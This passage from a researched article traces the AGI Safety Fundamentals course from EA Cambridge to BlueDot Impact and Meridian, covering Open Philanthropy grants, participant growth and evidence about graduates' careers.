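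The evidence mostly supports Bernardi on speed. One participant in the summer round thought they would have read most of the material eventually without the course, but said it had brought the best of it forward "by months or years". The 2022 figures look similar, since most of those who entered the field had wanted to before they applied. So the critics seem to have been right that many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Their earlier start is worth something, particularly if the field is short of people and AI is advancing quickly, but much less than the whole career of someone who would not otherwise have entered.

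The other objection was that the course might do harm by teaching people that artificial general intelligence could be possible and very powerful, which might inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi took this seriously, but replied that most applicants seemed to want to work on safety and were not simply curious about what AI could do. Bernardi also argued that everyone had heard of AGI after the release of ChatGPT, so the course could add little to the attention it was getting.

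Neither reply is very strong for the rounds EA Cambridge ran. All three had finished before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. As for the applicants' motives, Erwan had decided not to rely on application forms to measure interest in AI safety careers, because people might exaggerate to get a place. Even sincere applicants can change their minds, or take a well-paid job at a company that is trying to build AGI. Bernardi's list of alumni successes in 2022 included machine learning engineers at top software and machine learning companies, with no indication of whether they worked on safety.

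The follow-up of the 2022 course could have helped settle this. BlueDot Impact's staff looked up the careers of all 342 people, but reported only how many worked on AI safety, not how many of the other 219 were making AI more capable.

A better defence of the course is that AI safety was still a small field in 2022, so an extra person mattered much more there than an extra engineer did to the AI industry. The course could have lost a fair number of students to the industry and still done more good than harm, unless one of those students turned out to be unusually important.

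## How did the course become BlueDot Impact, and what became of the Cambridge group?

The people running AGI Safety Fundamentals left EA Cambridge in 2022 and founded BlueDot Impact. The Cambridge group kept its company, which is now called Meridian. Open Philanthropy has funded both since then. Its known grants to BlueDot Impact total about $32 million, while Meridian and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which operates under it, have received about $1.5 million.

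### The course team leaves

By 2022 EA Cambridge was running courses on AI safety and alternative proteins as well as its usual local group activities. BlueDot Impact explained in its EA Forum announcement that the team had set up a new organisation to "focus solely on the courses". Its founders were the people mainly responsible for the earlier rounds. They believed that many people had the skills to work on important problems but wanted more support before changing careers.

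The course changed less than its management. The same team ran the next AI safety round from February to April 2023, with Richard Ngo's curriculum, eight weeks of reading and discussion, and a four-week project. In its call for applications, the team said BlueDot Impact had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism". The team had also spent several months working with teaching experts on the discussions and finding better ways for participants to meet each other. Many people had wanted more opportunities to meet in 2021.

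BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* gives August 2022 as the founding date. The public announcement came later, probably in the last few months of 2022. When a reader asked about the name, which another organisation working on biosecurity already used, the team replied that it had discussed the clash in "August and September of this year". The call for applications, which linked to the announcement, had a deadline of 5 January 2023.

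### Who received the June 2022 grant?

Open Philanthropy's database lists a general support grant of $2,009,000 to BlueDot Impact in June 2022, two months before the founding date and roughly three to six months before the announcement. The team was still debating the name that autumn, so Open Philanthropy probably wrote or renamed the entry afterwards.

No company called BlueDot Impact existed when Open Philanthropy made its 2022 grant. The company dates from 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. Open Philanthropy's records don't identify the grant's legal recipient.

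One candidate is Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity legally named the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 2022. It was a fiscal sponsor, so projects such as CEA and EA Funds operated through it rather than as separate legal entities. BlueDot joined it in the year to June 2023. But the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists only £499,682 of income for BlueDot that year and nothing carried over from the year before, while the June 2022 grant was worth roughly £1.6 million. Some of that income may have been a separate £300,000 that Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot in June 2023. The rest of the 2022 grant could have gone to Effective Ventures' sister charity in the US, which jointly sponsored some projects.

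The other candidate is Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, which had run the course earlier that year. Effective Ventures gave the CIC a grant in April 2022, and the CIC repaid £500,000 of it after having "secured other funding". That funding may have been Open Philanthropy's $2,009,000 grant for the course team, in which case the CIC returned money it no longer needed. The dates fit well, but the accounts don't name the new funder, and the CIC also had an office and a local group to pay for.

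If the CIC received the June 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy paid EA Cambridge's company about eighty times the £21,200 it gave for AI Safety Labs, even if the departing team took most of the money with them.

The April 2022 grant is also missing from the EA Funds payouts described earlier. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) records £914,426 in grants to the CIC in the year to June 2022. The EA Infrastructure Fund and Animal Welfare Fund grants to the CIC totalled only about £250,000, so the April grant probably made up most of the rest. After the repayment, the CIC kept £414,426 from that year's grants.

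Open Philanthropy supplied more than two-thirds of Effective Ventures' grants and donations in the same year, so it may have paid for part of the April grant. But much of that money was for particular projects, and the accounts don't show which part of the charity made the grant.

Claire Zabel, whose team at Open Philanthropy funded this kind of work, was also a trustee of Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) disclosed that she had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about several of its projects, but did not name BlueDot among them. Trustees had to declare conflicts of interest at board meetings. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the overlap is a good reason to publish who received a $2 million grant.

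### The later grants

The table lists Open Philanthropy's known grants to BlueDot Impact and to the two Cambridge organisations that received money in 2024.

| Recipient | Date | Amount first published | Current amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | June 2022 | $2,009,000 | $2,009,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2023 | £300,000 ($388,890) | £300,000 ($388,890) |
| BlueDot Impact | July 2023 | £1,220,321 ($1,542,364) | £1,220,321 ($1,542,364) |
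| BlueDot Impact | August 2024 | £3,867,018 ($4,977,548) | $2,468,511 |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2025 | $25,649,888 | $25,649,888 |
| Meridian | September 2024 | Unknown | £717,807 ($957,080) |
| Cambridge AI Safety Hub | 2024 | £164,884 ($209,765) | Unclear; probably £463,268 ($589,903) |

The two 2023 grants to BlueDot came a month apart. Good Ventures lists the first as general support in *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) and gives the same purpose for the second. With the June 2022 grant, they bring the total for 2022 and 2023 to $3,940,254.

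In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $5 million over two years for BlueDot. A later version of the grant entry, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, gives $2,468,511, about half the original amount, and notes that the figure "was changed in February 2025". Neither version gives a reason for the cut. BlueDot's history still lists $5 million raised in 2024.

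Whatever caused the cut, Open Philanthropy remained interested in BlueDot. Four months later it recommended $25,649,888 over three years, or about $8.5 million a year. That annual amount is more than twice what it had given in 2022 and 2023 combined.

The five grants now total $32,058,653, or $34.6 million with the 2024 grant at its original value. On an older, undated page, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $35 million, so Open Philanthropy was probably its only large funder up to that point. By late 2026 BlueDot had raised $71 million. It doesn't name the sources of the money beyond these five grants, which could include further grants from Open Philanthropy under its new name.

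### From 400 participants to 10,000

EA Cambridge ran a pilot and a 168-person course in 2021. A further round, with 400 participants, began in January 2022, several months before BlueDot existed. BlueDot's history lists the 2022 round as its first AI safety course and mentions only reading groups in 2021.

The most likely explanation is that the team counts the 2022 round as its own and treats everything before it as a reading group. In a job advertisement, BlueDot Impact wrote that the Cambridge reading groups "evolved into the BlueDot courses". That fairly describes how the work began, but not the summer 2021 round. In its history, BlueDot also dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, although EA Cambridge offered a governance track in 2022.

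Fewer than 200 people took part in 2021, so leaving that year out makes little difference to the current total. BlueDot's history lists 400 people for 2022 and 900 for 2023, or 1,300 altogether, but in its review of 2023, BlueDot claimed that more than 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. It may have updated the review later, or the two pages may count different things.

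The courses have grown a great deal, though. For 2024, BlueDot's history gives a figure of 3,500 people trained, and its total had passed 10,000 by late 2026.

Better software made some of this growth possible. At the start of 2023 the course was on a static webpage, and staff needed five to ten minutes to move a student to another cohort. By the end of the year students could switch automatically, and BlueDot's own video-call system recorded who attended. The team could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, without more staff. In 2024 it began hiring teaching fellows to lead five to ten cohorts each, a way around EA Cambridge's old difficulty finding enough good facilitators. BlueDot also estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses.

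More recent courses are shorter, but most still take 25 to 30 hours, over either five days or five weeks, with about eight people in a discussion group. The summer 2021 course took about 25 hours over seven weeks, plus an optional project.

BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It now has 20 staff, mostly there and in London, and plans to reach 50 within a year. It also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. Its grantmaking makes it an intermediary like the EA Infrastructure Fund, and some of Open Philanthropy's money may now reach people through grants BlueDot chooses.

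### Have the later courses changed careers?

BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". The notice for Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact* gives a similar proportion, with around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs out of more than 5,000 people trained.

Both figures depend heavily on what counts as an impactful job, and they don't measure how many of these people would have had such jobs without the course. BlueDot deliberately recruits people who are already busy with demanding work, and its past students include technical staff at leading AI companies. Someone who worked at Google DeepMind before taking a course could appear in a count of graduates who work there now.

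BlueDot's own follow-up of the 2022 alignment course found 123 people working on AI safety, but only 20 of them had neither been in the field nor wanted to join it before the course. If the same proportion applied to the 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs, about 160 would be newcomers of this kind. That would still be a lot of people for a small field. This is only a rough guess, because later courses attracted different students and covered other subjects, and there are now more jobs in AI safety.

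In its review of 2023, BlueDot mostly relied on testimonials. One graduate said they could now hold their own in conversations with AI governance experts, and another said they had found someone to work with on a research project. These benefits are believable, but people who got little from a course are unlikely to appear in its testimonials.

BlueDot is much better placed to measure its effect than EA Cambridge was. It has attendance records and thousands of past students, and it could compare those students with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

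### The Cambridge group becomes Meridian

The CIC stayed in Cambridge after the course team left. Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that Robert Harling, a former EA Cambridge community manager, became a director in June 2023. The company kept its registration number when it became Meridian, so it is legally the same company that received $200,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2021.

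Meridian also presents itself as a continuation of the group, describing itself as "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge" in *Introducing Meridian, Cambridge's hub for impact-driven projects and people* (2024). By then it mainly ran a shared workspace with 30 desks and more than 100 members, including students, researchers and think-tank staff. Much of the community worked on AI safety, but members also worked on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and other subjects. Meridian said a grant from Open Philanthropy made membership free.

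That was probably the grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024), of £717,807 over three years for events, programmes, office expenses and staff salaries. So the company did receive a large direct grant from Open Philanthropy, but only in September 2024. The entry doesn't mention the £21,200 the company had received under its old name, so a search for either name would miss the other grant.

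A student group called EA Cambridge continued alongside the workspace, at least for a time. Its undated committee page lists Harling as director of the Meridian Office. If the group wrote the page after September 2024, the Meridian grant could explain why it thanked Open Philanthropy for so much of its work.

### The Cambridge AI Safety Hub

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals, is the closest thing in Cambridge to a continuation of EA Cambridge's work on AI safety. It runs workshops, fellowships and research programmes. There is no sign that it is a legal successor to the CIC. By July 2025 it was "housed under Meridian", according to its advertisement for a programme manager at £50,000 to £56,000 a year (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025, *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership*).

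Open Philanthropy originally listed its 2024 grant to the Hub as £164,884 (about $209,765), for events, programmes, salaries and other expenses. Its *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs*, updated in May 2025, now gives the amount as £298,384 (about $589,903). The new pound and dollar amounts can't both describe the same sum, because they imply an exchange rate of nearly $2 to the pound, compared with about $1.27 in the original entry.

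The £298,384 was most likely an addition to the original grant. The two sums total £463,268, or $589,903 at about $1.27 to the pound. In that case, the dollar figure is the correct total, and Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to Meridian and the Hub come to about $1.55 million. If £298,384 is the correct total instead, the Hub received about $380,000 and the two grants come to about $1.34 million.
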